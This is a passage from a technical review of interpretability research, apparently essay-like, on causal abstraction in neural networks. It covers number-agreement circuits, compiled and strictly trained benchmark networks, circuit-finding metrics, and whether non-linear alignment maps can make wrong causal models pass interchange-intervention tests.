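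Schiffman argues that the models share this mechanism, citing correlations across prompts between their positions along the direction. The correlations are 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. They stayed positive after he accounted for whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural. This is more telling than the raw correlations, because any two models that distinguish singular from plural subjects would show some correlation.

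### Decodable and used quantities in a two-layer transformer

A direction near the output doesn't show how the subject's number got there. In a transformer, components called attention heads have to copy it from an earlier token to the current one. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this step in networks with two layers and one attention head each.

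Most of their experiments used sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the last one that is still open, much as a verb has to find its subject across other nouns. Probes could read that bracket from the network, as well as the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. But these quantities differed in how much they mattered:

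| Intervention | Loss of accuracy on distant brackets |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth that the probe reads | about 0 points |
| Remove the two main directions for distance | 0 points |
| Remove two random directions | 20 points |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | 97 points |
| Block attention to a random token | 1 point |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network represents depth and distance without using them. But the probes read activations from the final layer, where attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing a quantity there shows only that the output doesn't depend on it from that point on. In an appendix, they removed eight of the same directions from the calculation that determines where attention goes, and the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 78 percentage points on average. So the network seems to use something along these directions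 before that point.

They then trained the same kind of network on agreement. Each sentence had one subject, up to three phrases containing other nouns that were randomly singular or plural, and a final token where the network had to choose the verb form. Four networks, trained from different random starting points, reached 99% accuracy however many other nouns there were, which rules out both the nearest-noun rule and the majority rule.

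In three of the four networks, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used attention in the first layer, and failed when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention in both layers. The choice of verb therefore depends on information that comes directly from the subject. Blocking attention cuts off everything the subject's token holds, so it doesn't show that this information is the subject's number, though little else in this template could help the network choose the verb.

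They say that in this task, too, some quantities can be decoded from the network without being used by it, but the evidence is weak. A probe could decode the number of other nouns in a sentence, but it failed on unfamiliar sentences, and they report no figures for removing that information. They also copied activations from intact runs into runs with a changed input. Accuracy recovered completely when they did this at the second attention layer or later, but they acknowledge that this was inevitable, because nothing after that layer could reintroduce the change.

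### Number agreement across languages

If a model has a variable for the subject's number, it might use the same one in several languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, two of them built to be multilingual. They used DAS to find a single direction that controls agreement in one language, then swapped activations along it in another language. For instance, they could learn a direction from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then test whether swapping along it changes the model's prediction from "è" to "sono" in the Italian equivalents.

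They trained a separate direction for each layer and each part of the sentence, and tested it on 100 new pairs with CausalGym's measure. At every position and in all four models, the directions had a greater effect in other languages than on either of two controls, one with random labels such as "dog" and "run" and the other with different grammatical tasks. The difference was always statistically significant.

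The researchers trained the direction on real verbs and used the unrelated words only for testing, so this control with random labels checks whether the direction is specific to number. It doesn't show how easily DAS could have found a direction for "dog" and "run" if they had trained it on those words. But a direction that only fitted peculiarities of the English examples would be unlikely to work in Bulgarian, which has a different alphabet.

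Because the templates are translations of one another, a direction might still depend on matching words instead of grammar. Boguraev and colleagues checked this by testing the directions with other verb forms, and the effects were again mostly well above the controls. Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar, which a simple link between translated words wouldn't explain. But such languages also tend to share words and tokens, and the study had too few languages to separate the two causes.

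The experiment also shows that where the model stores the subject's number depends on the layer. In early layers, swaps worked best at the subject. In middle layers, they worked at the words that follow it, and in late layers, at the last word before the verb. A researcher who searches only the subject or only the last token will therefore miss the number in some layers.

The variable may have different values in two languages even if it transfers between them. English distinguishes only singular and plural, but Arabic also has a dual for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues point out that a swap learned in English might work less well in Arabic for this reason, but their method couldn't show that a third value was the cause.

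### How the agreement circuit changes during training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) tracks subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. Pythia is a family of models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Up to step 512, the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B chose the correct verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence in 99% of pairs. At the end of training it did so in 95%, and its errors were in sentences with an attractor.

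To find the parts responsible, Yao and colleagues used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the gap, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the base's verb is than the source's verb. They then copied some neurons or attention heads from the source and calculated

sufficiency = (gap on base − gap after swap) / (gap on base − gap on source)

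In the final Pythia-1B, the gap is 3.48 on the base, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. On the source, the gap is −3.48. A swap that moves the base's gap to −2.29 has a sufficiency of 5.77/6.96, or 83%, and makes the source's verb about ten times as likely as the base's. The paper also calculates necessity, the share of the original gap that disappears when the parts take their average values.

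Pythia-1B's performance on agreement hardly changed after step 2,000, but the components that produced it did. At first, two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the verb's position. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and many of the same neurons now acted through it. In each of the smaller models, too, the three most important heads at step 2,000 were not the same three as at the end of training.

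The number of neurons at the subject also fell, though not steadily. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons in the smallest group with at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The threshold is fairly low, because a sufficiency of 50% only brings the gap to about zero, where the model on average prefers neither verb but hasn't switched to the source's.

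For the final Pythia-1B, they assembled a circuit by hand, with 18 neurons and one head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the verb's position. Its sufficiency was 83%, compared with 88% for the same head together with every neuron in the relevant layers. They then tested it on other kinds of sentence:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase ("The key to the cabinets") | 78% | 83% |
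| With a relative clause whose subject is the main noun | 86% | 89% |
| With a relative clause whose object is the main noun | 76% | 80% |
| Without an intervening noun | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia articles | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues built the circuit only on the first kind of sentence, so the similar scores for relative clauses and natural text are good evidence against a separate mechanism for each structure. Activations from one kind of sentence could also control the verb in another. The circuit did worst on sentences without an intervening noun, and these were a poor source of activations for the other kinds. This is similar to the separate mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs in GPT-2, though the difference in Pythia is much smaller. The circuit also failed when an adverb followed the rest of the template.

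Copying just one of the head's 256 directions had about the same effect as copying the whole head (71% sufficiency compared with 68%), while copying the other 255 had almost no effect. This direction is better evidence for a number variable than a direction near the output, because it links activity at the subject to a verb several words later. The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and about equally weakly to singular nouns and non-nouns, so the model seems to mark plurals and treat everything else alike.

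Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. The team chose the circuit's parts partly by judgement, so another researcher might choose a somewhat different set.

A causal model that includes only the subject's number fits Pythia-1B about equally well at training steps 2,000 and 143,000, since it doesn't specify which head carries the number. Only the alignment between the causal model and the network would have to change.

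### Two values instead of many

Agreement has exact rules, as arithmetic does, but each swap can show less because the only answers are "is" and "are". In the example of adding three numbers, a well-chosen swap had eight possible predictions, and a wrong answer could reveal that the location held X instead of X + Y. If a swap in an agreement test should produce "are" and the model still outputs "is", the location might hold the attractor's number, part of the subject's number, or nothing that the model uses. The size of the change in probability provides some extra information, which is one reason these studies measure it.

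The number of the subject, singular or plural, always matches the number of the verb, whereas a partial sum of 11 in an addition task can lead to many different totals. This makes the causal model for agreement hard to distinguish from the trivial model, whose only variable is the answer. Swaps near the subject help to distinguish the two models, as do tests with verbs that the search didn't use, but more swaps at the last token would not.

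Some sentences require the model to track more than one number. In "The farmer that the parents love confuses", "love" agrees with the plural "parents" and "confuses" agrees with the singular "farmer". Inside the relative clause, the model has to remember both numbers and keep them separate, much as it would have to remember two open brackets. A test with two source inputs could change one number and check that the other verb stays the same. The agreement experiments described here tested one verb at a time, so their results support a single number variable for each verb, not for the whole sentence.

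Researchers have also mostly used subjects whose number is visible on the main noun. In "The key and the cabinet are", both nouns are singular but the subject is plural, so a network that only detected plural nouns would choose the wrong verb. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, used subjects such as "Alice and Bob". The 23 attention heads he isolated for them chose the correct verb only 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the full model, and he warns against drawing conclusions from such poor results. It is therefore still unclear whether the direction that researchers have found represents the number of the subject or only that of its main noun.

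## Networks whose algorithm is known in advance

Nobody knows for certain how Pythia-1B picks a verb or how Llama-3.1-8B adds, so researchers can't check a causal model of either network against the algorithm it actually uses. To find out how often a causal model with a high IIA describes the correct algorithm, they need networks whose algorithm they already know.

Some researchers test methods by checking whether they recover explanations that people worked out by hand. A popular choice is a circuit, or set of components and connections that together perform a task, in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found this circuit by studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs, one component at a time. Swapping a component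 of the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components had more effect than some inside. These averages leave out one first-layer component that Wang and colleagues hadn't studied, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time when swapped. Given these results, a method that disagrees with the published circuit could well be right.

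### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, with no training at all. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. One short program computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

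share = average of is_x over this token and all earlier ones

On the input x, a, c, x, the variables have these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the share by the position gives the number of x's so far.

Tracr reserves separate coordinates of the residual stream for each variable. At the start, the network writes a 1 into the coordinate that stands for the current token. A feed-forward layer reads the coordinate for "x" and writes is_x to another. An attention head then attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, averages their values of is_x, and writes the result into the coordinate for the share. Components that the program doesn't use have weights of zero.

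The location of every variable is known, so the result of every swap is known too. If the second token of the source input is "x", copying that token's is_x value into the example above must raise the share at position 4 from 1/2 to 3/4.

However, compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their variables overlap. Trained networks often use overlapping directions to store more quantities than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In a compiled network, even a search over single coordinates would find is_x, though the same kind of search failed on the trained equality network. Testing on a compiled network therefore can't establish whether a method can find variables spread over many neurons. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream to make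 it more realistic, but the unused components stayed at zero.

### Training a network to follow a causal model

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022, produces more natural weights. The researcher chooses a causal model and decides in advance which part of the network should hold each variable. Training then rewards the network for giving the predicted answer after a swap, as well as for ordinary correct answers:

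loss = error on ordinary inputs + difference between N(b; L ← s) and C(b; V ← s)

For example, to make a network compute X + Y at a chosen location L, one would copy the values at L from the run on (7, 4, 6) into the run on (2, 3, 4) and train the network to answer 15. The loss is almost the same as the one DAS uses to search for a location, but here the location is fixed and training changes the weights.

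Training with this loss never swaps the parts of the network that have no variable assigned to them, so those parts can affect the output even though the causal model leaves them out. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a network should compute 3x + 2 in the first of its three parts. The second part could add x and the third could subtract it again. The network would still give the right answer on every ordinary input and after every swap of the first part. But with x = 1 in the base and x = 4 in the source, swapping the second part would change the answer from 5 to 8.

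Gupta and colleagues therefore added a third term, which penalises the network if swapping a part with no assigned variable changes the answer. They called the resulting method *strict* interchange intervention training and used it to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the causal model is a Tracr network whose attention heads and feed-forward layers are the variables. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. The tasks include reversing a sequence, removing repeated tokens, checking whether numbers are prime and spotting spam keywords. The remaining network follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences with names.

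The main evaluation used 16 of the program networks, which Gupta and colleagues trained until both kinds of swap gave the intended answer every time on validation inputs. In 12 of them, swapping any single component outside the circuit changed less than about 1% of answers on a separate test, and the largest change in the other four was 9%. Without the third term, components outside the circuit often had a substantial effect.

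### How well known the known answer is

The strict networks pass the test they were trained on, but their results under other interventions are mixed. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit at once with their averages. If the circuit alone computed the output, accuracy should barely have changed. On the 14 tasks with discrete answers, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. The network that computes the share of x's did worst. Most of its answers were off by between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

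Replacing single components with zeros, including components outside the circuit, also affected the output of several networks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that such replacements can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Averages and zeros differ from the activations the network had in training, and a component outside the circuit may supply a constant that later components depend on. This explanation seems reasonable, but the circuits are known to be correct only for the kind of intervention used in training.

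For the 69 networks added later, they made the third term harder to satisfy by swapping a random half of the outside components at once. This discourages backups, where one component takes over when another changes.

They checked in two ways how closely the networks resembled normally trained ones. First, for the program that computes the share of x's, they compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of a network trained normally on the same task. On a measure where 0 means identical, the compiled network scored 6.87 and the strict one 0.16. Second, they ran an automatic method for finding circuits on all three kinds of network, removed the parts it rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed as it was set to reject more. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracy changes had a correlation with those of normally trained networks of 0.80 for strict networks and 0.57 for compiled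 ones.

I find the second check more convincing because two networks can have similar-looking weights and still store their variables differently. Neither check shows that a network would have learned the same algorithm without being made to.

### Scores of methods that look for circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose replacement makes little difference. One version of subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and another learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and a slower variant averages the gradients over several intermediate points.

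The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC did best and ordinary EAP did worst, although ACDC's lead over the slower variant of EAP was not statistically significant. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing on components. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

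MIB, the benchmark that tested the carry, includes a single network of this kind in its other half, which compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained it themselves on the task of completing sentences with names, following the InterpBench recipe. The scores are again AUROC over connections:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Swapping each connection separately | 0.28 |
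| EAP, three versions | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| EAP with averaged gradients, two versions | 0.71 and 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 |
| Comparing activations, without interventions | 0.71 |

Arad and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition reprints the random score and the five EAP scores in the InterpBench column of a table. The caption's note that lower is better applies only to the other columns, which use a different measure. None of the methods that teams entered has a score in the InterpBench column, so the competition's progress on circuits was in preserving a model's behaviour with few connections, not in recovering a known circuit.

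The score of 0.28 is odd, because swapping each connection separately measures its effect directly, while EAP only approximates it. The same method was also among the best on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the method may have detected a real difference between connections but ranked them in the wrong direction. ACDC, which also relies on swaps, came first on the 16 networks. With only one network in MIB, it's hard to say which result is the exception.

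All of these methods look for components. InterpBench can't yet test whether DAS finds the right subspace, because training assigns each variable to a whole attention head or layer. Gupta and colleagues leave the assignment of variables to subspaces for future work.

### Testing the measures themselves

A separate question is whether a measure such as IIA can distinguish a correct causal model from an incorrect one when the alignment is given. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (July 2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with accepted high-level descriptions. They cite a precedent from 2017, when Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and failed to recover how it was organised.

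The ten systems include a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a logic circuit, the MOS 6502 processor and a Tracr transformer that ranks the tokens in a sequence. For each one, Méloux and colleagues wrote the correct causal model and its alignment with the system by hand, then made faulty versions. The measures they tested were based on output comparisons, probes, shared information or interventions. Only those based on interventions reliably separated the correct models from the faulty ones.

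They also proposed a measure of their own, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). It is the average distance between the two sides of the equation that defines a constructive abstraction:

CAE = average over interventions i of distance(τ(state of N after i), state of C after ω(i))

Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as the output, and it changes several variables at once. It also sometimes adds noise to parts of the system that the causal model leaves out, to test whether they matter.

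Six small experiments each contained one fault that ordinary outputs would not reveal. The table shows which measures gave the correct and faulty versions significantly different scores over 100 runs.

| Fault | IIA | CAE without noise | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal model omits a quantity that affects the output | missed | missed | found |
| The system has a hidden backup path | missed | missed | found |
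| An intermediate variable has the wrong formula, and a later step compensates | missed | found | found |
| The causal model includes a step that has no effect | found | found | found |
| The rule is wrong for a value that never occurs | found | found | found |
| The causal model omits the effect of a real step | missed | found | found |

In the backup experiment, the network's output is "m or (exactly one of a and b)", but in the causal model it is just m. If a and b are always equal, swapping m can't reveal this difference, but changing a alone does.

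When IIA misses a difference between a system and a causal model, that isn't always a flaw in IIA. In the third experiment, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the causal model computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Copying m from a source with x = 5 gives an output of 13 in both. IIA doesn't require the numbers inside the system to equal those in the causal model, so a 10 in the system can correspond to a 15 in the model. I think this convention is sensible for neural networks, where nobody knows beforehand which activations mean what.

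The last two results for IIA are harder to understand. In the final experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then 1.5m + 0.5, but the faulty causal model calculates the output from x alone, as 3x + 2. If x is 1 in the base and 3 in the source, copying m from the source run into the base run makes the system output 11, while the causal model predicts 5, so an ordinary interchange intervention should expose the fault. It also shouldn't expose a wrong rule for a value that never occurs, since no source input could supply that value. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite in both cases, so they probably implemented IIA differently from the studies of neural networks.

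CAE found all six faults, but its inventors also designed the experiments. In the main benchmark, only the logic circuit and the gene network have parts that the causal model leaves out, so the noise test has nothing to change in the other systems. The noise can also make a correct causal model look worse by pushing the system into states it never normally reaches, as happened in the fifth experiment. That would be a bigger problem in a trained network, where enough noise in almost any component might change the answer.

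Tests on the Tracr transformer showed how many interventions are needed to detect an error in a causal model. The faulty causal model gave the first token the wrong rank whenever that token was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ sequences of length ℓ. Detecting this error 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or 38 for a sequence of 15 tokens. The number needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network. By the same formula, an error on one input in a thousand would take about 2,500 random interventions to detect.

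### Whether the constructed networks are too easy

A network trained to keep each variable in an assigned head may be much easier to interpret than one trained without that constraint. Language models also use the same components for a huge number of tasks, whereas each InterpBench network performs only one. A method that succeeds on InterpBench might therefore fail on GPT-2.

Gupta and colleagues reply that failure is still informative, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This argument holds as long as the constructed network is easier than the language model in every way that matters to the method. Compiled networks seem easier than strict ones, since ACDC generally recovered their circuits at least as well. But strict training can create its own difficulties. Gupta and colleagues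 found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every swap worked, and they suggest the small gradients as a reason for EAP's poor results. On Llama-3.1-8B, which nobody trained to follow a circuit, EAP was among the best methods at preserving the model's behaviour on the task with names. Llama has no known circuit to compare with, so EAP could still have found the wrong one, but its failure on InterpBench may be due more to the small gradients than to a flaw in the method.

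## When a wrong causal model passes the test

Even if every swap in a subspace gives the answer that the causal model predicts, the network may not compute the model's variable and store it there. The alignment map, the function that the search applies to the activations before each swap, may compute the variable instead. A different causal model might also pass at the same place. Or the swap might change the answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing.

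### How an alignment map can do the network's work

DAS restricts the map to rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. In principle, a researcher can apply any invertible function φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to get activations that the rest of the network can process.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what follows if φ can be any such function. They proved that if a network solves a task, then for *any* algorithm that solves the same task there is some φ with which the network passes every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

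1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
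5. The network answers every input correctly.

The three-number sum illustrates the idea of the proof. The hypothesis here is that the network adds Y and Z first. The function φ fills every coordinate with a number that encodes the whole input. There are always enough codes, because there are more real numbers than inputs on the list. The coordinate assigned to Y + Z therefore identifies all three numbers being added.

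If the base is (2, 3, 4) and the source is (7, 4, 6), the swap leaves a code for (7, 4, 6) in one coordinate and codes for (2, 3, 4) in the others. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the researcher can define φ⁻¹ to map it to any activations that φ⁻¹ doesn't already assign to something else. The hypothesis predicts 2 + 10 = 12, so the researcher picks activations that make the network answer 12. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are enough for every mixture to have its own because slightly different activations give the same answer. For the hypothesis that the network adds X and Y first, a different φ⁻¹ makes the network answer 15.

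In effect, φ contains a table of the causal model's predictions, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

Most of the assumptions are mild. Transformers with random weights provably satisfy the second assumption almost surely, if one ignores rounding. In a test of a small trained network, no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although earlier work suggests that it rarely does in practice.

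The proof needs the fifth assumption, which seems to exclude untrained networks, only for runs without a swap. A swap mixes two different inputs, and the mixture is new to the network regardless of how it would have answered either one. A flexible enough φ could therefore get a high IIA from a network that can't do the task at all.

### Non-linear maps on trained and untrained networks

The proof doesn't show that a search would find such a φ. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on a network with three layers of 16 neurons. They compared whole neurons, rotations like those in DAS, and a non-linear φ, which was a small invertible neural network.

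With rotations, the IIA for the two equalities fell substantially by the third layer, as in the original study, but with the non-linear φ it was nearly perfect at every layer. The fall depends on the kind of map, so it doesn't by itself show where the network stores the equalities. The third layer still contains the information, in a form that a rotation can't separate.

The causal model with a copy of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although a suitable φ should exist according to the theorem. The non-linear φ seems to have been too small. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on 1,280,000 pairs, it reached no more than 55% even on those pairs. It reached over 99% on its training pairs when there were only 1,000 of them, but it seems to have memorised them.

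They also took measurements that explain why the first object is hard to recover. Among the inputs, the closest pair that agreed on both equalities was about half as far apart as the closest pair that didn't. In the third layer, the closest pair that agreed was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that didn't. The network still represents different objects differently, but the differences are tiny, so φ has to magnify them.

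Most worryingly, the most flexible φ reached an IIA of over 80% for the two equalities even in randomly initialised copies of the network, which had learned nothing.

A second experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The input has three pairs of objects. If A, B and C stand for whether each pair matches, the network must evaluate

(A and B) or (B and C)

which is logically equivalent to

B and (A or C)

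Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first formula and another follow the second. They then looked for both algorithms in each network at the layer they had trained. Half of the predictions differed from the base answer, so a swap with no effect would score 50%.

| Network trained to follow | Map | IIA for the right formula | IIA for the other formula |
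|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | Rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | Non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | Rotation | about 100% | about 65% |
| B and (A or C) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

In one swap on the first network, only B is true in the base and only A is true in the source. "A and B" and "B and C" are false for both inputs, so a layer that stored just these two values would be in the same state each time, and no swap could change the answer. But the second formula predicts that copying "A or C" from the source changes the answer to true. To match this prediction, the non-linear φ must recover traces of A and B that the intended algorithm no longer needs, and then produce activations that make the network output "true".

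The third experiment moved to language models, which had to complete sentences with a name, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The causal model has one yes-or-no variable, whether the giver is the person named first. Copying this variable's value from a sentence with the opposite order should make the language model name the other person.

The networks were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear φ, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. Training lowered the IIA for the two smallest models. These two never learned the task, even when fully trained, but φ could still make them seem to follow the algorithm.

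In one untrained model, the loss stayed flat from step 4,000 to step 6,000 of training φ, then suddenly dropped. Loss curves often have this shape when a network learns a task, but this model's weights were frozen, so only φ could be learning.

### Whether a flexible map works on new names

The usual reply to the theorem is that it only proves that some φ exists. It doesn't guarantee that a search can find φ from a limited number of examples, or that φ will work on inputs that weren't used in the search. Sutter and colleagues made this point themselves and tested it on the 410-million-parameter model.

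In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but most of the names in them had appeared in training. When the test used entirely different names, no working alignment was found in the untrained model. In the trained model, the non-linear φ still scored 100% and a rotation scored reasonably high. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, even though φ was equally flexible in both.

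This is a strong reply, but it has limits. Most researchers would use new sentences as held-out data, and those weren't enough. Researchers have to guess what φ might have memorised and hold out exactly that. The test also doesn't help with the networks trained on A, B and C. Their inputs were lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were always new, and the wrong formula still passed.

A failed search for a non-linear alignment is also weak evidence against a causal model. Sutter and colleagues tried five other versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random starting points. One of them learned the task, but the search found no alignment in it. The researchers suspect that they hadn't tuned the search well enough.

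### Is linearity a principled limit?

Restricting φ to rotations avoids most of these problems. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the IIA with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the IIA with an eight-layer non-linear φ was nearly perfect from the start. But is there a good reason for the restriction, other than that it gives believable results?

A rotation can pick out and separate quantities that the activations contain, but it can't compute whether two objects match or whether A and B are both true. Later layers begin by multiplying activations by weights, so a neuron can respond directly to a quantity stored along one direction. If reading a variable requires several more steps, and φ does those steps, the experiment doesn't show that the network does them too.

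Networks don't have to store variables linearly. Some recurrent networks clearly don't, because they keep a symbol's position in the size of a vector. Sutter and colleagues also count the number helix in language models as evidence for non-linear storage. That example is weaker, because the helix lies within a linear subspace, and a swap can copy the whole subspace. They cite this clarification of what "linear" should mean.

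Using rotations to learn how networks store information is also circular. The results with Pythia seem to favour linear storage, because the score for rotations followed what the model could do. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They add that rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task. Wu and colleagues also used rotations to get their 69% from a copy of LLaMA with random weights.

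Researchers who train probes had the same argument earlier about how complex a probe should be. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one. Muratore and Mathis restrict their own method to linear maps because they consider success with a non-linear map weaker evidence.

The best reason to require a linear map φ is therefore that it limits how much of the computation φ can perform itself. This holds whether or not the network stores everything linearly. The network may still encode a variable that a rotation fails to find. When a non-linear φ succeeds, the researcher has to show that the network, not φ, computes the variable.

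### Which changes of representation preserve a causal model

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (October 2026) prove a theorem that suggests non-linearity isn't the problem in itself. They start from a network description that already has a correct causal model and whose coordinates fall into blocks, each representing one variable. They ask which ways of rewriting the coordinates keep every causal model built on those blocks correct.

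Any invertible change within a block is safe, no matter how non-linear it is. Moving coordinates to new positions is also safe, as long as we keep track of which variable each coordinate belongs to. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every other change breaks at least one causal model.

Their example of an unsafe change has two blocks, X1 and X2, each containing a single 0 or 1. The new coordinates are

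Y1 = 1 if X1 and X2 differ, otherwise 0

Y2 = X2

The new coordinates lose no information, since X1 is 1 exactly when Y1 and Y2 differ. But to set X1 to 0, we now have to make Y1 equal to Y2, so the value we write into Y1 depends on the current value of Y2 instead of being a constant. Reading X1 also requires both coordinates.

A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular causal model. If the model depends only on whether the two bits in a block differ, flipping both bits preserves it, even if the decision to flip them depends on another block. The theorem concerns changes that preserve every causal model on those blocks.

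Whether a map is safe depends on whether it mixes blocks, not on whether it is linear. A rotation that mixes two blocks is unsafe, while even a complicated recoding inside one block is safe. The φ in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is an extreme case of mixing, because it writes the entire input into every coordinate. But the theorem doesn't show which map a researcher should trust, since it assumes that the correct blocks are already known. DAS searches for those blocks, so it has to try rotations that mix the original neurons.

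Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment on artificial data. They trained a reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct the same kind of input, then kept the four of those ten that did so accurately. When they edited one block of the reference network and translated the edits block by block into the other four, the edits had nearly the intended effect. The squared error was 0.009 to 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.008 when the four networks reconstructed unedited inputs. The networks' design matched the way the data was generated, so the experiment is an illustration and not yet evidence about language models.

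### Several causal models for one network

A rotation can compute a sum but not an equality. Suppose a layer stores X, Y and Z in three separate coordinates, and only later layers add them. A researcher looks for X + Y in this layer, along the single direction halfway between the X and Y axes.

Between the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (7, 4, 6), X + Y rises by 6. The swap splits this difference equally, adding 3 to X and 3 to Y. The activations become (5, 6, 4), and the network answers 15, as predicted. The same trick works for the other two pairs:

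| Hypothesis | Activations after the swap | Network's answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y first | 5, 6, 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Y + Z first | 2, 4.5, 5.5 | 12 | 12 |
| X + Z first | 5.5, 3, 7.5 | 16 | 16 |

All three orders of addition would have an IIA of 100%, for every base and source. A researcher who tested only X + Y could easily conclude that the network adds those two numbers first. Looking inside the subspace for a smaller part that holds X alone, as Geiger and colleagues did for equality, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the subspace is a single direction and has no smaller parts. Testing X, Y and Z separately would show that all three are still available.

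Muratore and Mathis point out that such ties occur partly because IIA uses only the causal model's answers and never its other variables or rules. Two causal models that predict the same answers for the tested swaps therefore get the same score.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ties are. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true, so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit several subspaces of it.

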